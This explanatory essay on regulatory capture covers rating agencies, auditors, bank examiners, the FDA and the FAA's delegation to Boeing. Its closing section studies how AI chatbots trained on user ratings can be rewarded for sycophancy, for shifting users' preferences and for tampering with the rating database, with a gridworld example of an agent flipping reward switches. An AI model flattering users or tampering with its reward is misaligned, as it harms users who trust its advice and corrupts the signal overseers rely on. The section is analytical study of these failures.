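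*Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA slices of CDOs with published ratings from both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than slices with a rating from only one of them. If shopping had been the whole problem, the slices with two ratings should have been safer. The two agencies often disagreed about the underlying debts, yet they typically approved AAA slices of identical size, which is hard to explain unless at least one of them was adjusting its answer to match the other's.

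### Why reputation wasn't enough

Credit rating agencies have long argued that they can be trusted because they couldn't sell ratings that nobody believed. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) shows when this argument fails.

In their model, the agency studies an investment and privately concludes that it is good or bad. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays the fee only if it wants the rating published, which it never does when the rating is bad. An agency that has found a bad investment can therefore be honest and earn nothing, or call the investment good and collect the fee. Investors discover the lie only if the investment defaults, and they then ignore the agency from that point on. The agency inflates the rating if

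φ > e × p × ρ

where φ is the fee, e is the chance that the agency's private conclusion is right, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the future profit that a ruined reputation would cost.

Suppose ρ is 500, e is 0.9 and the fee is 60. If bad investments default 20 per cent of the time, a lie costs the agency 90 on average, which is more than the fee, so it tells the truth. If they default only 10 per cent of the time, as they might in a boom, a lie costs 45 on average and the agency lies. Booms may also bring in more investors who take ratings at face value, which raises the fee an issuer will pay for a good rating. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006.

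The model overstates how much reputation deters lying, because it assumes that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake once an investment has defaulted. In practice, an agency can blame bad luck or a flawed rating model.

Having many clients does little to keep rating agencies strict, though DeAngelo hoped it would stop auditors from risking all their clients for one. According to SEC figures that Bolton and colleagues cite, 11 banks arranged 92 per cent of the deals in a sample of CDOs built on subprime mortgages, so losing even one bank would have hurt an agency. The other clients also wanted high ratings and had little reason to leave an agency for being lenient. Only the investors, who weren't paying the agencies, had such a reason.

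Punishing rating agencies doesn't seem to have changed much either. S&P and Moody's paid large settlements to the American government over their ratings of mortgage securities and promised to keep business concerns out of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that either agency became less reluctant to impose costly downgrades afterwards.

### More inspectors, more leniency

In Bolton and colleagues' model, investors can be worse off with two rating agencies than with one, because an issuer can take its business from one to the other. Car inspections in New York State provide a much larger test of the same idea.

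New York State licenses private garages to test exhaust emissions and fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. The garages can't compete on price, but a garage that passes a car may win the owner's repair business, which can be worth over $2,000 a year. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found that owners were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car.

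The study covers all 28 million computer-based tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, and counts each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. The estimates in this table adjust for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood.

| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996–2000, whose tests are easier to rig | +0.25 |
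| Cars from 2001 onwards | About 0 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages | About 0 |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |

Only 7 per cent of cars fail, so even a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate means that one more rival gets about one failing car in a hundred through the test. The first rival to open nearby has roughly three times the effect of the average one.

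The differences between the rows are more convincing than any single number. The effect vanishes for garages that have no customers to lose, which would not be explained by nearby garages learning tricks from each other or by drivers in busy districts maintaining their cars better. The sharp change at model year 2001 is especially useful evidence. A mechanic can wipe a car's stored fault codes before the test, but doing so also resets some indicators that take about 50 miles of driving to recover. The rules allow two unset indicators on cars up to model year 2000 and only one on newer cars, and extra rivals made a difference only where the looser rule applied.

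Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies estimating that garages fraudulently pass between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should fail. Extra local competition can explain only a little of that, because a garage with no rivals nearby still wants the owner's repair work, and the owner can still drive to the next town.

Individual inspectors did not need a bribe either. They earned an hourly wage, and investigators rarely found cash payments. The garage received the side payment, in the form of future repair business.

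### Auditing something that didn't happen

A carbon offset is harder to check than the result of an emissions test, because nobody can directly measure most of what the auditor has to judge. An offset is a credit for greenhouse gas emissions that a project, such as protecting a forest, prevents. The project's developer sells the credits to companies that want to compensate for their own emissions. To get the credits, the developer hires and pays an auditor, and a body called a registry then issues them. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) explains that the auditor has to judge whether the project would have happened anyway, whether it just pushed the emissions elsewhere and whether the benefit will last.

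In July 2025, Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, a former US Environmental Protection Agency official, published a study of carbon offset auditors in *Science*. They looked up who had approved 95 projects that had claimed far too many credits. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that the projects had passed 305 audits, about three each. Of the 33 auditors accredited by Verra, a leading registry, 21 had carried out at least one of these audits. According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025), Coglianese and Giles blamed the auditors' failures on both economic incentives and unconscious bias in the client's favour.

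This is strong evidence that the audits missed the problem, and that repeating them didn't help when the developer chose the auditor every time. It is weaker evidence that the payments caused the failure. Coglianese and Giles picked the projects because they had already turned out badly, as their account on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets* page shows. So the figures don't show how often auditors err, or whether auditors paid by someone else would have erred less. Even a careful firm that has done hundreds of audits is also quite likely to have at least one bad project among them.

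Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replied that the criticism misunderstands third-party auditing. The auditors' trade body also rejected the study. REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* quotes it as saying that auditors check whether a project follows the registry's methods, and that the registry decides whether to issue credits. This defence has some force, because if the official method exaggerates how much forest people would have cut down without the project, an honest auditor who follows it will approve too many credits.

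Paying auditors from a common fund would still leave conflicts of interest among those who write the methods. Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability in the VCM* (2025) points out that the bodies that write the methods also earn revenue from every credit issued, and that some developers wrote the methods for their own projects. Buyers of offsets may not complain, since a cheap credit with a certificate serves their purpose whether or not the project's trees are still standing.

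### Directors and the chief executive they supervise

Shareholders elect directors to hire, pay and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. In *Pay Without Performance* (2004), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued that the chief executive often has more power over the directors than they have over the chief executive.

Their argument starts with how directors get and keep their seats. In a typical American company, shareholders vote on a single list of candidates proposed by the board, and the chief executive can usually influence who is on it. A director who objects to the chief executive's pay may be left off the next list and become known to other boards as a troublemaker. A friendly director can hope for another term, business for the director's own firm or a company donation to a favourite charity. Loyalty and good manners also discourage objections, and most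 of the money at stake is not the directors' own. A director who owns 0.005 per cent of the shares loses only $500 if the board overpays the chief executive by $10 million.

Bebchuk and Fried thought outsiders' outrage was the main limit on executive pay, so boards had a reason to favour pay that outsiders would overlook, such as generous pensions, or stock options that pay out when the whole market rises. This would explain why so much executive pay seemed to have little to do with performance.

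If they are right, boards should become more lenient as the chief executive gains influence over who sits on them. Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen tested this in *Co-opted Boards* (2014), using records of large American companies from 1996 to 2010. They measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. They were also paid more, though their pay was no more closely tied to performance. Directors with no business ties to the company counted as independent under the usual rules, but they made much less difference if they had joined under the sitting chief executive.

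Successful chief executives stay longer and so see more directors join the board, which could by itself explain some of this pattern. Coles, Daniel and Naveen controlled for length of service and past performance, but companies don't choose directors at random, and some of what makes a chief executive's job secure won't appear in any database.

Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier offered a rival explanation of high pay in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). A slightly better manager is worth far more to a huge company than to a small one, so as companies grow they bid more for the same talent. They estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016 per cent, but that is still $16 million at a company worth $100 billion. The pay of American chief executives and the value of large companies both rose about sixfold between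 1980 and 2003.

The match is weaker over a longer period. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found that executive pay barely grew from the 1940s to the 1970s, although companies grew a great deal. The talent theory also doesn't easily explain why pay varies with who appointed the board, since the market price of a manager shouldn't depend on that. Competition for talent may well explain most of the general rise in pay, while managerial power may explain why some boards pay more than others.

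### What the reforms changed

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before it collapsed. Consulting work gives a client more leverage over its auditor. In the earlier example, an auditor with 100 a year at risk expected to lose 50 by telling the truth. If consulting brings in another 100 a year, the expected loss doubles to 100. The client can also discreetly threaten to withdraw the consulting work, whereas a listed company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it.

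The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, system design, valuations and several other services, and the ban was still law in 2026. Auditors may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The evidence for the ban was mixed. In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors had earnings that looked more suspicious. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that year that such companies were no less likely to get a going-concern warning.

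Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the client still pays the auditor, but a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor instead of managers. How much this increases the auditor's independence depends on who chose the directors.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and is paid from a pooled levy on listed companies, so an audit firm can't cut its inspector's income. Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in, and Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) used this to test the effect of inspection. Foreign auditors that the board could inspect issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls than those it could not.

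The levy didn't prevent every form of capture. The audit firm KPMG hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on its internal training exams. The board is also vulnerable to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a provision to abolish it and hand its work to the SEC. The provision failed in the Senate, and the board still had its levy at the start of 2026.

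Since 2016, the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, though member states may allow up to 20 if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Rotation reduces the future income a client can threaten to withdraw, and an auditor in its final year has none left to lose. But an auditor who could win a second ten-year term has the most to lose just before the tender. If it earns 100 a year and an honest report would cut its chance of winning from 100% to 50%, its expected loss is 500, compared with 50 if only one more year of fees were at stake.

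New auditors also have to learn the client's business. In Italy, which introduced compulsory rotation in the 1970s, Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found lower-quality accounts in the first three years after a change of auditor. The European rule remained in force in 2026. The American board considered a similar rule in 2011 but dropped it after fierce opposition from companies and audit firms.

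Credit rating came closest to a Gujarat-style reform. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker to create a board that would assign a rating agency to each new structured security, such as a CDO. The final Dodd–Frank Act told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC reported in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but it never adopted the system, and in 2026 issuers still choose and pay their raters.

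The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, denies that the reform is necessary. It argues that issuer payment gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even in the crisis, lower-rated mortgage securities defaulted more often than higher-rated ones. Those defaults show that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they don't rule out inflated ratings, because the order would be the same if every rating were two notches too high.

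A more serious difficulty is telling whether an assigned agency has done its job. Bolton and colleagues find that paying agencies in advance, whatever their verdict, removes their reason to inflate ratings. Issuers could still shop around unless the law made them publish every rating they requested, and an agency with a guaranteed fee might not work carefully. Gujarat checked its auditors' work by repeating their measurements within a couple of weeks, but a bond may take years to default. Suppose 1 per cent of a careful agency's top-rated bonds default, compared with 2 per cent of a careless agency's. If each agency rated 500 such bonds, there would be about 5 defaults against 10, a difference that chance could easily hide or create.

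But a regulator wouldn't have to wait for defaults. The surveillance department that Griffin and Tang studied reran the same model on the same CDOs within six months, and its figures helped to predict which ratings would fall. An assigning board could commission a similar recalculation from people who never meet the issuer, and give less work to agencies whose original figures were consistently more optimistic than the recalculated ones.

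## Records and inquiries: public regulators who depend on the regulated

Unlike auditors and rating agencies, government regulators don't sell their judgements to the companies they judge, and a bank or an airline can't dismiss one for a harsh report. But many regulators get part of their funding from industry fees, lose staff to the industry and rely on it for information, so people are quick to call a lenient regulator captured. Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof would also require them to show that regulation shifted away from the public interest, and that the industry intended this shift and helped to cause it.

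### What a pro-industry decision proves

A decision that pleases an industry is weak evidence of capture, because almost every rule makes somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that anyone who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is bound to find both.

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Later economists explained this as a favour to existing stations, which supposedly wanted no new competitors. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* summarises what David Moss and Jonathan Decker found in the historical record. Radio engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that the sets people already owned would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want commercial stations to take more of the spectrum. Broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

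The public interest is harder to identify than the industry's wishes. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. By this test, an agency legally required to promote an industry is doing its job when it does so, even if the law is unwise. But the industry may have shaped the law too, as Stigler thought it usually did.

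Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, also distinguish whether capture exists from how much harm it does. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits of 100 and costs 60. If industry influence reduces the benefits by 25, the public still gains 15. They call this weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If industry influence reduces the benefits by 50, the public loses 10 and would be better off without the rule or with a new agency. This is strong capture, which they suspect is rare.

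Wallach calls their standard exceptionally demanding and notes that they can't name one case that indisputably meets it. Their nearest candidate is the old airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, but they find the proof incomplete even there. Such a strict test makes sense before abolishing an agency or disgracing its staff, but someone designing an agency can act on less evidence. If examiners go easy on firms that their income or careers depend on, that is a good reason to change the arrangement, even if no firm asked for a favour.

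### Two sets of examiners at the same bank

An American bank can choose who supervises it by choosing its charter. Nationally chartered banks answer to a federal office, while state-chartered banks answer to their state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Comparing the ratings of state and national banks would be misleading, because risky banks may seek out lenient supervisors.

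Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining most state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, at smaller banks, every 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this timetable to compare state and federal examiners at the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in grave trouble).

Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades and 69 per cent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, but only 45 per cent of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating got worse after a federal visit and then partly recovered after a state one. The gap was widest in the score for the bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Since the calendar determined which examiners came when, it's very unlikely that federal examiners happened to arrive whenever banks were in trouble.

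Banks held more capital and admitted to more bad loans under federal examiners than under state examiners, and some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before a federal visit.

The state examiners' leniency may have done damage. Banks were more likely to end up in severe distress if federal examiners had previously rated them much more harshly than state examiners had. A gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40 per cent higher chance of severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues stated in their 2013 draft that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but in the version published in 2014 they wrote that it "may" do so. The caution is right, because leniency was not randomly assigned to states. The leniency itself is now well enough established for other researchers to build on. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) treats a bank's place in the rotation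 at the start of the 2007–2009 financial crisis as a nearly random assignment to strict or lenient supervision.

The reasons for the leniency are less clear. Each row of this table describes a difference of one standard deviation.

| Difference between states or banks | Gap between state and federal ratings |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% wider |
| Larger bank | About 30% wider |
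| More state examiners leaving for jobs in finance | About 25% narrower |
| Slower growth in local house prices | About 20% wider |
| More spending on training examiners | About 10% narrower |

State departments charge banks according to their size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. Large banks get more leniency, which would be expected if fees bought it. But Agarwal and colleagues had no figures for the fees, and large banks might also get more leniency because they employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to move to another supervisor.

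Unemployment mattered most, which suggests that state officials were protecting local jobs and lending. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, but most of their measures were blunt. The number of a state's officials convicted of corruption, for example, is a poor guide to the conduct of its bank examiners. Besides, a bank needn't corrupt anyone if closing it would hurt the state. It is in the same position as the builder whose customer dares not complain while the kitchen is half-fitted.

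The most direct evidence on fees comes from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide converted to a savings bank, which put it under OTS supervision. Agarwal and colleagues cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which found that Countrywide had wanted to escape closer scrutiny from its existing regulators. Washington Mutual, the biggest savings bank, supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of the OTS's revenue, according to a 2011 report by a Senate investigations subcommittee. In an email, the OTS's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, yet the agency didn't force it to repair its lending.

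Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had done their work. Their superiors were responsible for the supervisory failure, and they had an incentive to keep a bank that paid the agency large fees. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd–Frank reforms.

### Drug reviews against the clock

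Until 1992 American taxpayers paid for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and reviews were slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let the FDA charge drug companies, and the agency promised to meet deadlines in return. By 2008 the FDA aimed to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months, and fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviews.

A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so no single decision changes the agency's income. But the FDA does depend on the industry as a whole, because the law authorizing the fees expires every five years and the agency negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. If the FDA kept missing those targets, it could lose money that now pays for much of its staff.

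In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent.

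Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and said the FDA had missed many too. Such errors matter when the numbers are this small. The comparison is also less reliable because an application may reach the deadline when reviewers had doubts about the drug from the start.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) confirmed in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that decisions pile up before deadlines, and again linked those decisions to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they had corrected the data and added omitted factors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's side was assessing its own work, but Carpenter had also been defending a claim he had already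 published.

Regulators also rush when no industry deadline is near. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* reports that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times cause more hospital admissions and deaths. *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that the deadlines in the fee law don't explain this pattern. According to an FDA spokesperson, almost 40 per cent of approvals came in December in the years before the fee law, and approvals have been more evenly spread since. So haste appears risky, but the fee law may have partly moved it to other dates.

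Patients had also demanded faster reviews, most visibly the AIDS activists who besieged the FDA's headquarters in 1988. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker approval under the fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew had taken at most about 56,000. If those figures are roughly right, any capture here was weak in Moss and Carpenter's sense. Comparing drugs approved in different months can't test Carpenter's broader worry, which, as Wallach describes it, is that dependence on fees let the industry set the terms of debate about how to regulate drugs.

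### Jobs on the other side

Chicago Booth's *Should we stop revolving door* cites a count by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. In five years, former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed 789 notices that they intended to represent outside companies before the agency, some within days of leaving. The count shows how common this practice is, but not whether anyone did a favour in return for a job.

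In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann looked for such favours at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Patent examiners suited the study because each makes many similar decisions, for many firms, and leaves a record of all of them. According to Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, the study covered over 10,000 examiners and a million applications, and around 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms, which file applications on inventors' behalf.

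Patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. The extra patents made broader claims and were cited less by later patents, which suggests lower quality. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that examiners joined those firms because their applications were good. *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2017), an earlier version of the study, used firms' locations to infer which others the examiners might plausibly have joined, and found that examiners were lenient towards those firms too. The effect weakened in recessions, when firms were hiring fewer examiners.

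These records don't show any firm asking for leniency or offering a job in exchange, so they don't meet the intent requirement in Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The public still got worse patents. For that to happen, examiners only had to believe that leniency would help their job prospects.

In 2015 Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal published a study of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had handled 284 civil cases about false accounts from 1990 to 2007. They judged the lawyers' toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether it sued the chief executive and whether criminal charges followed. Lawyers who went on to join firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than their colleagues, but in Washington they found some signs that lawyers had been currying favour.

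The difference between the two findings can be explained by what the future employers value. A company facing an SEC lawsuit wants a lawyer who has won such lawsuits, so a government lawyer can improve their chances of being hired by winning in open court. A patent firm gains directly when an examiner grants its application, and nobody argues the other side before the examiner. Chiou had pointed to the same contrast in an analysis of ambitious overseers. Bank examiners look more like the SEC's lawyers, since the states that lost more of them to finance were stricter.

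However, the SEC study covers only the cases that the SEC brought. A lawyer who wanted to please a future client could most easily do so by never opening a case, which would leave no trace in the court records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes from the literature that the effect varies by agency, which is a reason to doubt any single rule for all of them.

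### The drilling regulator and the Gulf spill

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds, and it also policed rig safety.

The national commission that investigated the spill reported in January 2011 that the MMS had had a built-in incentive to promote drilling since its creation in 1982. Drilling in deeper water increased both revenue and danger, but Congress and successive administrations didn't fund oversight to match. An Interior Department review board counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 installations in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with 5 inspectors for 23 installations on the Pacific coast, where drilling was unpopular.

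There was also much impropriety. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in one Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from companies. One inspector visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it and reported no violations.

Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist, accepts all this but denies that it explains the disaster. In Wallach's account, Carrigan argues that the agency put energy production first because there was a broad public consensus that it should. Critics cite the agency's haste to open 5.8 million previously closed acres of the Gulf, but Congress had ordered that opening in 2006. In March 2010, three weeks before the explosion, President Obama had also proposed more offshore drilling. Moss and Carpenter conclude that voters and legislators had given the MMS aims that might not be compatible.

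Carrigan is persuasive about leasing. If the public interest is what the law commands, the MMS was following it, and the gifts in Louisiana don't change that. The argument is weaker for safety rules. In 1991 the agency proposed requiring every operator to adopt a formal safety management plan. The industry objected and offered a voluntary standard instead, and the rule became compulsory only in October 2010, after the spill. No comparable public demand caused that delay. The commission's evidence of a safer proposal, industry resistance and a long delay comes close to meeting all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements.

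It's still uncertain how much a tougher regulator would have helped that night. The crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them that the well wasn't sealed. Federal rules didn't require that test, and the commission blamed this partly on regulators who lacked the expertise to keep up with deepwater drilling. Such a lack of expertise can come from industry pressure on budgets, but also from low pay and legislators with other priorities.

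The Interior Department split the Minerals Management Service into three offices in 2010 and 2011, one each for revenue, leasing and safety inspections. This removed one conflict of interest, because inspectors no longer shared a chief with the people who sold the leases. But all three offices still answered to the same department, and the Treasury still earned more when companies drilled more. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that restructuring the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

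### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new aircraft design, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. The Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

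Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both planes had software called MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of. On each flight, it repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply.

The majority staff of the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. Boeing therefore stood to gain from not disclosing changes that might require this training. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more scrutiny and more training, so they proposed describing it to outsiders as part of an older system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

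A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared the consequences of reporting it.

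In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA kept formal authority over the design while Boeing acquired much of the real authority. Boeing gained some of it by deception. In January 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Being deceived doesn't make a regulator captured, but the House investigators also documented cases in which FAA managers who knew the relevant facts overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

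Congress, encouraged by the industry, had also pressed the FAA for years to delegate more, and it passed a law to that effect in October 2018, weeks before the first crash. Boeing intended to hide MCAS, but the system of delegation that made this easy was lawful public policy.

A law of December 2020 gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees may represent it and forbade managers to interfere with their work, but Boeing still pays them. By then the FAA had also withdrawn Boeing's right to certify that newly built MAX planes were fit to fly, and it later did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it returned part of that work to Boeing, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff taking alternate weeks. If far fewer defects were found in Boeing's weeks, the alternation could expose leniency, as the rotation of bank examiners did. But the FAA would have to watch the schedule, because the factory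 might hold a doubtful plane back for a few days until Boeing's turn, whereas a bank can't postpone its examination to get the more lenient examiner.

### Changing careers and budgets

In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying dozens of planes that had missed inspections for cracks. The airline's manager for regulatory compliance was a former FAA inspector who had worked under that supervisor. The Transportation Department's inspector general recommended regularly rotating supervisors between airlines. In 2008 the House voted for rotation and for a two-year cooling-off period before former inspectors could represent an airline to the FAA. Congress enacted the cooling-off period in 2012, but not the rotation.

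Such a rule lets the inspector take the job and bans only the most useful part of it, but even a partial barrier helps in Laffont and Tirole's model. The patent study suggests that the rule would help most where one official decides alone and the future employer gains from leniency. At the SEC, it could backfire by giving lawyers less reason to build a record of victories. There is little direct evidence that cooling-off periods make regulators stricter, and there is some evidence that they discourage people from public work. Raymond Fisman and colleagues found that when American states restricted what legislators could do after leaving office, fewer new candidates ran.

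Rotating examiners breaks up friendships but also loses knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues found that states with more experienced examiners were less lenient, so an agency that keeps moving people could lose some of the strictness it hoped to gain. Alternating between state and federal supervisors revealed who was lenient, but it also gave the lenient examiners more influence, because the strict ones came only half as often. Previously, both had overseen the same banks in every cycle. Once they alternated, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar national banks and savings banks, and their reported bad loans fell.

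Paying a regulator from general taxation removes the largest payer's hold over it, but doesn't ensure that it has enough money. The companies the MMS policed didn't set its budget, yet Congress still left it badly underfunded. An industry can also lobby the legislators who control a regulator's budget. Until 2008, a small federal office supervised the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it could spend only what Congress approved each year. In 2004, while the office was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, the company's lobbyists tried to get Congress to withhold part of the office's budget until it had a new director. The office described this in its own 2006 report on Fannie Mae.

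Congress replaced that office in 2008 with an agency that charges the two companies directly and needs no annual vote. This made the regulator more dependent on the companies it regulates, but with good reason. A company gets less leverage over its regulator from a charge it can't avoid than from a yearly budget debate that it can lobby. The OTS's reliance on fees was dangerous because savings banks could stop paying them by moving to another supervisor, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no other supervisor to switch to.

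The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the financial crisis, draws its funding from the Federal Reserve under a formula, so it does not depend on fees from lenders or an annual vote in Congress. Congress can still change the formula, and in 2025 it cut the bureau's maximum funding from 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 per cent.

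## AI systems that shape the approval they are trained on

Developers train conversational AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. But people rate an answer after reading it, which can change how they feel, what they believe and, over time, what they want. Training can therefore reward answers for their effect on the rater as well as for their usefulness.

A chatbot's answers can influence its judge directly, whereas a bank that wants a more lenient examiner has to work through the examiner's career or budget. If the judge is the user, the principal and the overseer are the same person.

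If flattered users approve of the chatbot's responses, training makes the next version flatter more, and if they object, it flatters less. Users as a group therefore receive flattery in return for approval. No individual user makes this exchange, because the chatbot gives the compliment before the user rates the response, and a thumbs-down doesn't take it back.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant, she clicks thumbs-up, and she loses the money. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot pleases a user against her own interest, and it can happen even if she wants the truth. She can't check the forecast, so she may judge it by what she already believes. Firms end up with yes men in the same way. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents an economic model in which the amount of flattery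 depends on how firm the user's prior belief is, how much the AI model knows about the topic, and how accurate its maker advertises it to be.

Or the chatbot might talk with her for months, until she cares less about security and more about daring. The chatbot has then changed her preferences, and she sincerely approves of advice she would once have rejected. Finally, if the chatbot can write to the database that stores the ratings, it can turn her thumbs-down into a thumbs-up. This interferes with the reward signal itself, so the reward no longer depends on her opinion.

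Better information would protect her from the flattery, since she would be angry to learn how restaurants usually fare. It wouldn't undo the change in her preferences, because she would still approve after seeing the same facts. If the chatbot can edit the ratings, even a wise rater can't help.

### Tampering with the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own reward, and distinguishes this from exploiting a badly chosen reward. The residents of Hanoi who farmed rats to collect a bounty on their tails were exploiting the reward, whereas tampering would have meant improperly influencing the clerk who counted the tails.

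In one example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want each diamond to earn a point and each rock to lose one, but the program that computes the reward starts with these values reversed. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The grid also has two switches that let the agent change the rewards itself. An agent that maximises its reward will make both rocks and diamonds worth a point and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the program computes a score of 3, but the intended score is −1.

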